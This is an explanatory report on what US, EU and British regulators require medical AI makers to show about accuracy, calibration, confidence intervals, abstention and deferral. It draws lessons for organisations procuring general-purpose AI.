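# What regulators of medical AI require about model uncertainty, and what buyers of general-purpose AI can take from it

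## What are uncertainty, calibration and deferral, and how is medical AI regulated?

Medical AI is software that draws inferences from patient data, such as whether a photograph of the retina shows eye disease or how likely a patient is to die after a heart attack. Much of this software is legally a medical device, so its maker must satisfy a regulator before selling it. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because a wrong result can mean a missed cancer or a needless biopsy, regulators and medical statisticians have long worked on questions that buyers of other software seldom ask: how often a system is wrong, how uncertain each result is, when the system should give no result, and who takes over when it gives none.

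Those questions now matter to buyers of general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as large language models, that can be used for many tasks their developers did not specify. Organisations acquire these models through procurement, in which they set out what they need, compare suppliers and sign a contract. No regulator authorises a language model for summarising contracts in the way that the FDA authorises a retinal screening device, so buyers have to decide what evidence to demand and write that demand into the purchase contract. Medicine already has definitions, tests and legal wording for this, but it is less certain how much of it applies to general-purpose AI, because the medical rules assume a device with a stated purpose and some way to establish the right answer.

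### Average performance

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The AEYE-DS device checks retinal photographs for it without a doctor's involvement. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the device's maker, reported three trials of it in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. They compared the device's results with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the right answer. In these trials, the standard was the majority grade of three expert readers, who graded a fuller set of images without knowing the device's output.

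The percentages published for the first trial fit the following counts. The device flagged 53 of the 57 patients who had the disease according to the reference standard, a sensitivity of 93%. It cleared 370 of the 405 patients without the disease, a specificity of 91%. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to have the disease, which is the positive predictive value. The device flagged 88 patients, 53 of whom had the disease, so this value was 60%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who did not have the disease, was 99%.

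Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Prevalence was about 12% in this trial. In a clinic with a prevalence of 3%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 25%, so about three in four positive results would be false.

In many systems, sensitivity and specificity also depend on the operating point, the threshold at which a score becomes a yes or no. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious patch of skin, strongly favours catching disease over avoiding false alarms. The FDA's summary of the device, which the consultancy site Innolitics reproduces in *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, puts its sensitivity for skin cancer at 95.5% and its specificity at 20.7%. The agency accepted the low specificity because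 it judged that finding more cancers outweighed the excess referrals.

### Two meanings of uncertainty

A sensitivity of 93% measured on 57 patients is an estimate, and another 57 patients would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval for AEYE-DS was wide, from 83% to 97%, because so few participants had the disease. The 2018 *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* had 198 participants with the disease and a narrower interval, from 81.8% to 91.2%, around an estimate of 87.2%. That trial led to the FDA's first authorisation of a diagnostic AI that works without a clinician. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues treat the older device's lower sensitivity as a gap still to be closed. But the two intervals mostly overlap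 and the trials enrolled different patients, so the figures do not establish that the newer device is more sensitive.

A confidence interval of this kind describes average performance, and even a narrow one does not help identify the 35 false alarms among the 88 patients flagged. A system needs a confidence output for that, meaning a number, band or phrase indicating how likely its result for one case is to be right. AEYE-DS includes none in its result, which reads either "detected" or "not detected", so a borderline case and an obvious one get the same wording.

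DermaSensor comes closer, displaying with each positive result a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the lesion's signal resembles that of malignant lesions. The score is not a probability, but a fact sheet from the maker, also called DermaSensor, allows a rough conversion: 5.9% of lesions scoring 1 to 3 were malignant, 18.4% of those scoring 4 to 7, and 39.6% of those scoring 8 to 10. A doctor who took a 9 to mean a 90% chance of cancer would greatly overestimate the risk. The company also warns in the sheet that results from the study's dermatology practices, which see many melanomas, may not hold in primary care.

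A proper probability can itself be uncertain. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CRASH, a calculator that predicts how patients will fare after a head injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Even if the 59% were exact, nobody would know whether this patient would be among the 59 in 100 who die or are severely disabled. The interval reflects a second uncertainty, about the 59% itself, which arises because the developers had a limited sample.

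Predictions are much less stable when that sample is small. Riley and colleagues built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500, and refitted each 10,000 times on resampled data to see how much the predictions varied. The smaller model gave one patient an estimated risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, a range that includes both reassuring and alarming risks. Such instability can change a decision. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, while the average across resampled models is 4.7%.

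They conclude that prediction models should indicate this uncertainty, but do not go as far as saying that every patient should be told about it. Other statisticians think that discussing uncertainty about the probability itself needlessly complicates a consultation, since a probability already conveys that the outcome is unknown.

### Discrimination and calibration

Two properties decide whether a system's probabilities are any good. Discrimination is how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Writing Y = 1 for a patient who has the disease,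 the condition is

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

for every value of p that the system gives out. In words, of the patients given 20%, about 20% turn out to have the disease.

A system can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose that no patient's true risk exceeds 50%, and that a model gives every patient exactly double their true risk. The order of the patients stays the same, so discrimination is as good as it could be, and measures based on ranking will not detect the error. But patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 10%. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, but the model predicts 200. A clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more would be treating those with a true risk of 10% or more.

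*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case with real models, a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on the records of 2 million patients. The AUCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who chose on AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and nearly doubled the number of men treated.

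Poor calibration often comes from a change of setting. A model developed in a hospital with many sick patients tends to overstate risk where the disease is rarer. A model that was accurate at launch can also lose calibration as patients and practice change, which is called calibration drift. Calibration applies to groups rather than individuals, so patients given a 20% risk may include some whose true risk is 5% and others whose true risk is 35%, and the model still counts as calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues consider correct estimates for every combination of patient characteristics a utopian goal. Weaker forms of calibration are achievable but get too little attention. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, calibration is the performance measure that machine-learning studies across medicine most often leave out.

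### Abstention and deferral

Abstention means that the system gives no result for a case. With AEYE-DS, the operator may retake a poor photograph, up to three attempts in all, then widen the pupils with eye drops and make three more. If all six fail, the device gives no diagnosis. This was rare. In the first trial, the device could analyse the images of more than 99% of patients, compared with 96% for the device in the 2018 trial. Both figures concern image quality. AEYE-DS still gives a yes or a no when the photograph is sharp but the diagnosis is uncertain, so a high rate of usable images does not show that a system abstains when the diagnosis is uncertain.

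Deferral means passing a case, or the final decision on it, to a person. US rules often include it in the definition of a device. In the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the regulation on one type of software that characterises lesions in medical scans leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician. The FDA entry for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, similarly rules out using it as the sole determining factor. Under both rules, a person considers the software's output and decides every case. A different design lets the system decide the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to a person.

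Abstention and deferral can occur separately. If a screening device abstains in a clinic with no arrangement for referral, the patient goes home without a result or an appointment. A sepsis alarm gives a result every time, but the doctor still makes the decision. A rule about when a system must withhold a result therefore doesn't determine who handles the case next, and a separate provision must cover that person's competence and time.

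### How a device reaches the market

Device regulation starts from intended use, meaning the stated purpose, users and patients for which the regulator authorises a device. The FDA has one regulation for skin-lesion software used by doctors trained in skin cancer, such as dermatologists, and another, written for DermaSensor, for software used by doctors without that training. Neither covers general screening of people with no suspicious lesion, because the evidence came from lesions a doctor already suspected.

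A device's class depends on its intended use and risk. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, class I carries the lowest risk and class III the highest, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most class II devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not make it less safe or effective or raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with no predicate whose risks the FDA can control without the strictest review. DermaSensor took this route in January 2024. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably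 safe and effective.

A device type can change class, and experts may disagree about whether it should. The FDA gave premarket approval to two skin-cancer aids for dermatologists, MelaFind in 2011 and Nevisense in 2017, and in 2022 proposed moving them to class II. Most members of its advisory panel thought too little was known about how the devices performed in real use. The agency disagreed but tightened the conditions. It completed the move in an order published in the Federal Register in March 2026, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026).

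The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply instead to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices against EU law. If the device passes, the maker may put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the Union.

### Which texts bind

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the statute at the top of the American system, with the FDA's regulations beneath it. Both are law, and so are special controls, which the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains are conditions that apply to every class II device of a given type. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software, in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require the maker to measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, and to give a confidence interval for each. These intervals describe uncertainty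 about the software's average performance. The rule does not require calibration or a confidence output for individual patients.

The 2026 order in the Federal Register sets binding conditions for skin-cancer software used by dermatologists. The software must reach at least 90% sensitivity for lesions with high potential to spread, unless the maker justifies a lower figure on clinical grounds. The maker must also show that doctors using the device are more accurate than doctors without it.

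Guidance, by contrast, sets out the FDA's current thinking, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. The agency uses "should" for recommendations, not requirements, as *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) states in its introduction. That document, the agency's main text on how makers should describe and test AI devices, was still a draft in October 2026.

Some documents labelled guidance impose requirements, because they contain the special controls for some older device types. According to the FDA's *Class II Special Controls Documents* page, the maker must address every risk that such a document identifies, but may do so either by following its recommendations or by other means that give equivalent assurance.

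## What must a maker show US regulators about a model's uncertainty?

A maker that wants to sell an AI device in the United States sends the FDA a marketing submission, a file of test results and documents on which the agency bases its decision. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives the fullest general account of what that file should contain. It covers all the main routes to market, including 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. Its requests about uncertainty appear throughout, from the model description to the public summary.

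### The standing of the draft

Every page of the document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". FDA invited comments until 7 April 2025 and, in the notice that opened the consultation, asked whether the recommended documents would be adequate for newer technology such as generative AI. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's device centre put the final version in its second tier, for documents it would publish if resources permitted, and that fiscal year ended without a final version. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the final version was now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The same list includes a first draft of advice on generative AI.

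The guidance will remain advisory even after the FDA finalises it, but the law behind it is binding. For example, labelling must give adequate directions for safe use, and the FDA suggests that one way for makers of AI devices to comply is to give clear information about the model's performance. Reviewers can also request anything else they need to evaluate a submission, so they may ask a maker about a recommendation it skipped.

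### The reference standard, the model and the threshold

Some of the uncertainty in a submission comes from the reference standard, the answers the maker scores the model against. The FDA recommends that makers explain how they established this standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did when it was equivocal or missing. If clinicians supplied the answers, the maker should also assess how much their readings varied. The usual confidence interval omits this uncertainty because its calculation treats every reference answer as correct. Two trials could report the same sensitivity and interval even if the expert readers nearly always agreed in one and often disagreed in the other.

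The agency also wants developers to have no access to the test cases, which should generally come from different sites than the training cases. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner, and testing it at the same hospital would then overstate how well it works elsewhere.

The description of the model itself should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent. It should include two explanations that bear directly on probabilities, one of how the maker determined any thresholds and one of "any calibration of the model output". Calibration here means an adjustment after training that brings raw scores into line with observed frequencies. If only 60% of the patients with a raw score of 0.8 turn out to have the disease, the adjustment converts 0.8 to 0.6. Because the wording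 is "any calibration", a maker that made no such adjustment has nothing to explain. Elsewhere, the draft uses "calibration" in its older engineering sense, for the routine procedures by which users keep a device accurate, so a search for the word will find two unrelated requests.

Some devices let a hospital choose the operating point. The FDA recommends that the maker of such a device describe each preset, its expected performance, and who may change the setting. Users should be able to tell which setting is active. If a hospital changes the threshold without new performance figures, it no longer knows how often the device is wrong.

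The same problem arises when the software changes between testing and sale. A maker should therefore record any differences between the tested and released versions and assess how they might affect safety and effectiveness.

### Evidence of performance

The FDA wants the maker to fix the protocol, the statistical analysis and the criteria for success before the validation study begins. This prevents the maker from choosing a favorable threshold or measure after seeing the results. The criteria normally apply to the confidence interval rather than to the estimate. If the goal is a sensitivity of at least 75%, the lower end of the interval has to be at least 75%.

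The draft's last appendix illustrates this with an invented device, software that screens electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for "Disease X". Its maker tests it on 25,000 patients, of whom 5,000 have the disease. The goals are for the interval's lower limit to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value. The software detects 4,200 of the 5,000 cases, a sensitivity of 84% with an interval from 82.9% to 85%. It also raises 3,400 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 55.3%, with an interval from 54.1% to 56.4%. Both lower limits meet the goals.

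If the study had included only 50 people with the disease and the software had detected 42 of them, sensitivity would still be 84%. But the interval would run from about 71% to 92%, and the device would miss its goal. The method therefore penalizes small studies, which a comparison of percentages alone would not do. It doesn't affect how ambitious the goal is. The draft sets no minimum sensitivity, so the maker proposes its own figure with a clinical justification.

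Intervals can also be misleadingly narrow when a study includes several images from each patient, because those images tend to resemble one another and carry less information than the same number from different people. The FDA recommends statistical methods that account for this.

Even a large study can give imprecise results for small groups. In the invented example, American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the sample, or about 325 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the sample overall, the group's reported sensitivity of 81.6% is based on about 65 patients, and its confidence interval would be roughly 70% to 89%. The FDA recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, but a study needs enough patients to support a firm conclusion about a group only if the maker makes a specific claim about it.

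The measures a maker reports depend on the device's output. For a yes or no, the draft lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios (how often a result occurs in people with the disease compared with people without it). For a continuous risk score, the list includes a calibration plot, which graphs predicted against observed risk. Tools that help clinicians judge how a patient's condition will develop "may need" calibration analysis, among other methods. The FDA does not state how closely predicted and observed risks should agree. A maker also does not have to display a probability. Many models calculate one internally and then convert it to a yes or no, and the draft does not suggest calibration measures for that output.

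The validation advice also covers whether clinicians perform better with the device than without it, and whether discarding poor-quality images makes the device look more accurate than it is.

### Repeatability

The FDA addresses one particular kind of uncertainty in individual outputs, which is how much they vary when a measurement is repeated. Unless a rule for the device type specifies otherwise, it suggests that studies of repeatability and reproducibility can help reviewers quantify this uncertainty. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator measures the same patient again with the same device. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change in a planned way, for example with another operator or another unit of the device.

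The draft suggests using the standard deviation of a patient's repeated scores and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, if a phone app estimates the risk that a mole is cancerous, and four photographs of the same mole give 18%, 22%, 26% and 30%, the mean is 24%, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, and the coefficient of variation is about 22%. If the app recommends a referral at 25% or more, only two of the four photographs would lead to one. The FDA gives phone-based skin analysers as an example of software that may be sensitive to small changes in angle or light.

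A device can be repeatable and wrong. A repeatability study does not include the reference standard, so a model that returned 24% every time for a patient whose true risk was 10% would get a perfect result. The study also covers only one finished model, so it can't reveal the instability that Riley and colleagues found by refitting a model developed from too few patients. Each of their refitted models would give the same answer every time it was run on the same patient data. The draft contains no request for makers to measure this instability.

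Repeatability studies are not always possible. Repeated scans may expose a patient to too much radiation, and a monitor that follows a changing condition never measures the same state twice. The FDA accepts both as reasons to omit the study.

### What users learn from the label

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions and other accompanying written material, explain what the model's output means and how to use it. This explanation keeps a doctor from mistaking a score like DermaSensor's for a probability. The labelling should also describe the data behind the model and its performance at each operating point, and give a confidence interval with every performance estimate.

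Known limitations belong there too, even those too minor for a formal warning. The FDA's example is a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A user who knows this has reason to be less confident when the model suggests that form. Such information gives some help with individual cases, but only if the user remembers it at the right moment.

If a maker adds further measures or graphics to put an output in context, which would include a confidence output, the labelling should also explain those. The agency lets the maker decide whether to include one, but warns that badly designed visual explanations of a model can seriously mislead users, and recommends testing them first. It also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A maker whose model fails in one group of patients might have to fix the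 model or exclude those patients from the intended use.

### What the public can read

For most authorisations, the FDA publishes a summary of the device and the evidence behind the decision. It recommends that the summary for an AI device describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other applicable measures of confidence and uncertainty. This wording could mean a confidence output for each patient or only intervals around average performance.

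The Disease X example supports the weaker reading. Its software gives one of three messages, none of which includes a probability: the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, the disease is unlikely, or the recording is too poor to use. The sample summary gives intervals for sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, but no calibration or repeatability results and no explanation of how the maker set the threshold. If the summary is adequate, a maker can satisfy the request without disclosing how uncertain the device's result is for any particular patient.

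The sample translates its percentages into numbers of people. Of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the software would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136. These counts are easier to understand than a positive predictive value, and a buyer of any classification software could ask for similar ones.

Its comparison with an older device is less helpful. The table describes the new software as better, with a sensitivity of 87% against the older device's 82%, but the 87% comes from data used during development. On the independent test patients, the software's sensitivity was 84%, which is inside the older device's interval of 78% to 85%. The document gives the 84% figure later, but a reader who stopped at the table would get too favourable an impression of the software.

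The FDA also offers an optional format for this material, the model card, which is a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Audits of earlier summaries found much more basic gaps. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 59 gave no sample size, so readers cannot work out even a rough confidence interval. Ninety-three devices had no public report of testing at more than one site, and only 17 summaries reported that the maker had considered performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found comprehensive performance results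 for 46.1%. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% omitted their age.

None of these figures is about calibration, but a summary that omits the sample size is unlikely to include a calibration plot. Both audits cover devices that the FDA authorised before January 2025, so they cannot show whether the draft has changed practice as the agency hopes.

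### What special controls add

Unlike the draft, special controls are legally binding. The FDA sets them when it authorises the first device of a new kind through the De Novo route, and they can apply long before they appear in the federal code. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two orders that added device types to the code on 30 November 2026. One covers software that analyses images from a swallowable camera capsule, and the other covers software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue. Both classifications date from December 2023, so they were missing from the code for almost three years.

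The rule for retinal diagnostic software makes several of the draft's recommendations mandatory. The maker must measure accuracy with confidence intervals, test how performance varies with the operator and the camera, and justify any decision to treat several samples from one patient as independent. The label must state what the device reports, whether that output is qualitative or quantitative, and how well the device performed for each output, with confidence intervals. AEYE-DS can meet all these requirements while giving only two possible results.

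Rules for predictive software address more directly whether a score can be trusted, but they may still not require the maker to show calibration. The eCFR entry for "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicators" covers software that warns of a coming event, such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The maker must validate the algorithm on independent data, assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output, and evaluate how the output correlates with the event it predicts. The label must say how far ahead the warning comes and state the key assumptions behind the calculation. Correlation is a weaker test than calibration, because a model that doubled every patient's true risk would still correlate perfectly with the true risk.

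These rules cover less than the draft, but they are binding. The law requires confidence intervals for a retinal device, whereas a maker can omit the calibration analysis the draft suggests and argue that its other evidence is sufficient.

### Disclosure by makers of health-record software

Hospitals also get predictive tools through their electronic health record systems. A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets rules for these tools through its certification programme for record software. Hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes, so developers have a strong commercial reason to comply.

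According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users of any predictive tool in their certified software, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known limits, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools under a separate requirement.

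This rule went further than the FDA's public summaries in one respect, because the information had to be available to the people using the tool. But it still only required disclosure, so a tool with mediocre accuracy could comply as long as its developer published the figures.

The ONC has now repealed its requirements for predictive tools through a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, completed on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, described the rule as eliminating the model cards for AI tools. Nonalgorithmic reported that it also removes the duty to apply risk management. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, noted that the office had scaled back its wider overhaul of certification since proposing it in December 2025, but it still repealed the requirements for predictive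 tools.

ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. After that, federal certification will no longer require a developer to tell a hospital how it validated a sepsis alert. A hospital that wants to know will have to ask, and should specify in the purchase contract what the developer must disclose.

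## What do European, British and international rules add?

EU medical device law already requires makers to state how well their products perform, so EU hospitals don't have to negotiate every disclosure themselves. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add more detailed duties for most medical AI in 2028. Neither law expressly requires makers to show that their products' probabilities are calibrated.

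### Accuracy and repeatability in EU device law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, applies to products from bandages to surgical robots. Its first annex sets out general safety and performance requirements, and a device must meet all those relevant to it before the maker may sell it. The annex doesn't mention AI, but it covers software, so it binds makers of medical AI.

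Diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function must provide "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose", and the maker must state the limits of accuracy. These are terms used for measuring instruments. A thermometer is accurate if its readings are close to the true temperature, precise if repeated readings agree, and stable if it stays accurate and precise over time. Its limits of accuracy might be 0.1°C either side of the reading.

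The limits of accuracy are harder to define for software that reports "detected" or "not detected". Sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals would be reasonable figures to give, but the regulation does not specify which ones it requires. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers software that predicts future illness. The regulation's definition of a medical device lists prediction and prognosis separately from diagnosis, so the maker of a calculator for the risk of death after a heart attack could argue that its product neither diagnoses nor measures anything.

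That calculator would still have to meet the requirement that all device software be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. The maker must also show that the product performs as intended, and the instructions for use must describe its performance characteristics and any remaining risks.

A companion regulation covers tests on samples taken from the body, including software that reads images of tissue. The measures of clinical performance it lists include sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive value, and likelihood ratios. Software that looks for cancer in a biopsy therefore has more explicit measures to meet than software that looks for it in a mammogram. The companion regulation's list also omits the calibration of probabilities.

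### What Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act add

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The maker's instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them.

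The choice of metric matters. In the first AEYE-DS trial, the device gave the right result for 423 of 462 patients, or 92%. A device that cleared everybody would have been right for the 405 patients without the disease, or 88%, and would have missed every case. Article 15 at least requires a maker to name its metric, so a buyer can see whether "accuracy" means the share of correct results or something more useful. But the maker can choose a metric that doesn't reflect calibration. The maker of a model like NICE Framingham could declare only the model's AUC, which wouldn't show that the model overestimates risk.

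Article 13 makes that kind of omission harder to defend. The instructions must give the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If a maker knows that its model overstates risk in clinics where the disease is rare, a buyer has good grounds to argue that the instructions should mention it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used.

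The same article requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A maker that displays a score like DermaSensor's would struggle to meet this duty without explaining that the score is not a probability. The duty applies to whatever output the maker has chosen, so it does not require a maker whose device gives a yes or no to add a confidence output.

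Another article, on risk management, requires makers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. The Act does not define the phrase, but it could cover a goal such as the minimum sensitivity in the FDA's Disease X example. This rule concerns the tests a system must pass, so it does not require makers to show probabilities to users.

The Act comes closest to addressing abstention in its provisions on robustness. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible technical solutions but does not require them. The preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside preset boundaries. A skin-cancer app that rejected a photograph of a carpet would fit that example, but withholding a result because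 a mole was a borderline case would go beyond it. Article 14 separately requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

### How the device and AI laws fit together

*FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025) is the main guidance on applying EU medical device law and the AI Act together. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of representatives of the member states, endorsed it in June 2025. It is not binding. Its starting point is that device law addresses the risks of software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI, so both laws apply at once.

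A medical AI system counts as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most medical AI meets this test. Software in the lowest device class generally does not, and neither do systems that a hospital builds and uses only in-house under the exemption in device law. A hospital that buys a sepsis model would therefore receive the information required by Articles 13 and 15, but a hospital that develops its own would not have to give its staff that information. The MDCG acknowledges the risks of in-house systems and promises further guidance.

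The maker of a high-risk device prepares one technical file covering both the AI Act and medical device law, and the notified body checks compliance with both in one assessment. The maker can add the AI Act's tests and documents to those device law already requires.

However, the notified body might not read every file, because the MDCG says that the sampling rules of device law still apply. Before issuing a certificate for medium-risk devices, the notified body must examine at least one representative device from each category in class IIa, or from each narrower group in class IIb. A CE mark on one of these products therefore does not prove that the notified body examined that product's accuracy figures, since it may have examined those of a related product instead. A buyer can reasonably ask whether the notified body reviewed the file for the product on offer.

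The FAQ is more helpful on procedure than on uncertainty. It says makers should ensure that users can understand a system's logic, limitations and behaviour, and mentions interpretation tools as one way to do this. It does not discuss calibration or confidence scores, or suggest which metrics suit a system that outputs probabilities. The FDA's draft is more detailed on those subjects, although it is also advisory.

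### The postponed timetable

The duties for high-risk medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, not on 2 August 2027 as the FAQ states. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 15.

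A maker that follows a harmonised standard, one drawn up at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until there is a standard on accuracy, makers and notified bodies have to decide for themselves what level is "appropriate" under Article 15.

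Some devices may be exempt from the new duties for years after 2028. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, if a maker lawfully puts one unit of a type and model on the market before the start date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The MDCG had previously taken the view that each unit counts separately, so a unit sold after the start date would have to comply even if the maker had sold identical ones before.

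A hospital buying a device in 2030 could therefore receive instructions that omit the accuracy information required by the AI Act. The exemption may not last long for frequently updated software, depending on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear how many public hospitals this deadline covers.

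The Omnibus also allows the Commission to narrow the AI Act's duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt measures specifying where device law already gives equivalent or higher protection, and in those areas it may limit particular AI Act requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 15. Device law does not fully match the AI Act on accuracy. It requires limits of accuracy for diagnostic devices and a description of performance for all devices, but it has no express duty to name the metrics or describe the circumstances that may affect them. If the Commission treated the two sets of requirements as equivalent, users could lose these details, which Article 13 requires.

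### Attempts to take devices out of the Act

Some legislators wanted to go much further. The AI Act lists the Union's product laws in an annex with two sections. Products covered by Section A, including medical devices, must comply with both the Act and their own product law. Products covered by Section B are exempt from most of the Act because their own laws are expected to include similar requirements eventually.

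In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to Section B (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Members of Parliament pursued the same move through the Omnibus. Health Action International objected in a campaign document, *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The European doctors' organisation CPME (2026) also opposed the move and called for stable legislation.

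How much users would have lost depends on what legislators added to device law in return, and when. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, but limited the loss by requiring the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. An exemption with no such deadline would leave Articles 13 and 15 without a replacement.

Parliament's plan for medical devices failed in the negotiations over the Omnibus. The industry association MedTech Europe said that the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed and that both sets of rules continue to apply. The association described the reform of device law as the next opportunity to address its concerns.

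That reform was still under way at the start of December 2026. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that Parliament's health committee had adopted its position. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, responded that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the exemptions would also matter to hospitals. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text before anything changes, so devices remain in Section A for now.

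### Britain and Canada

British device law is based on the EU directives that the 2017 regulation replaced. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, require makers to validate their software and to design programmable systems for repeatability, reliability and performance. The duty to state limits of accuracy covers devices with a measuring function but, unlike its EU successor, does not mention diagnostic devices, so it is less clear whether it applies to software that classifies images.

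The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has acknowledged that the old classification rules place much medical software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. In its 2022 roadmap for software and AI, it planned to move many of these products into higher classes and to issue guidance on interpretability and on models that change after sale. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so British hospitals get some of the benefit of EU assessment.

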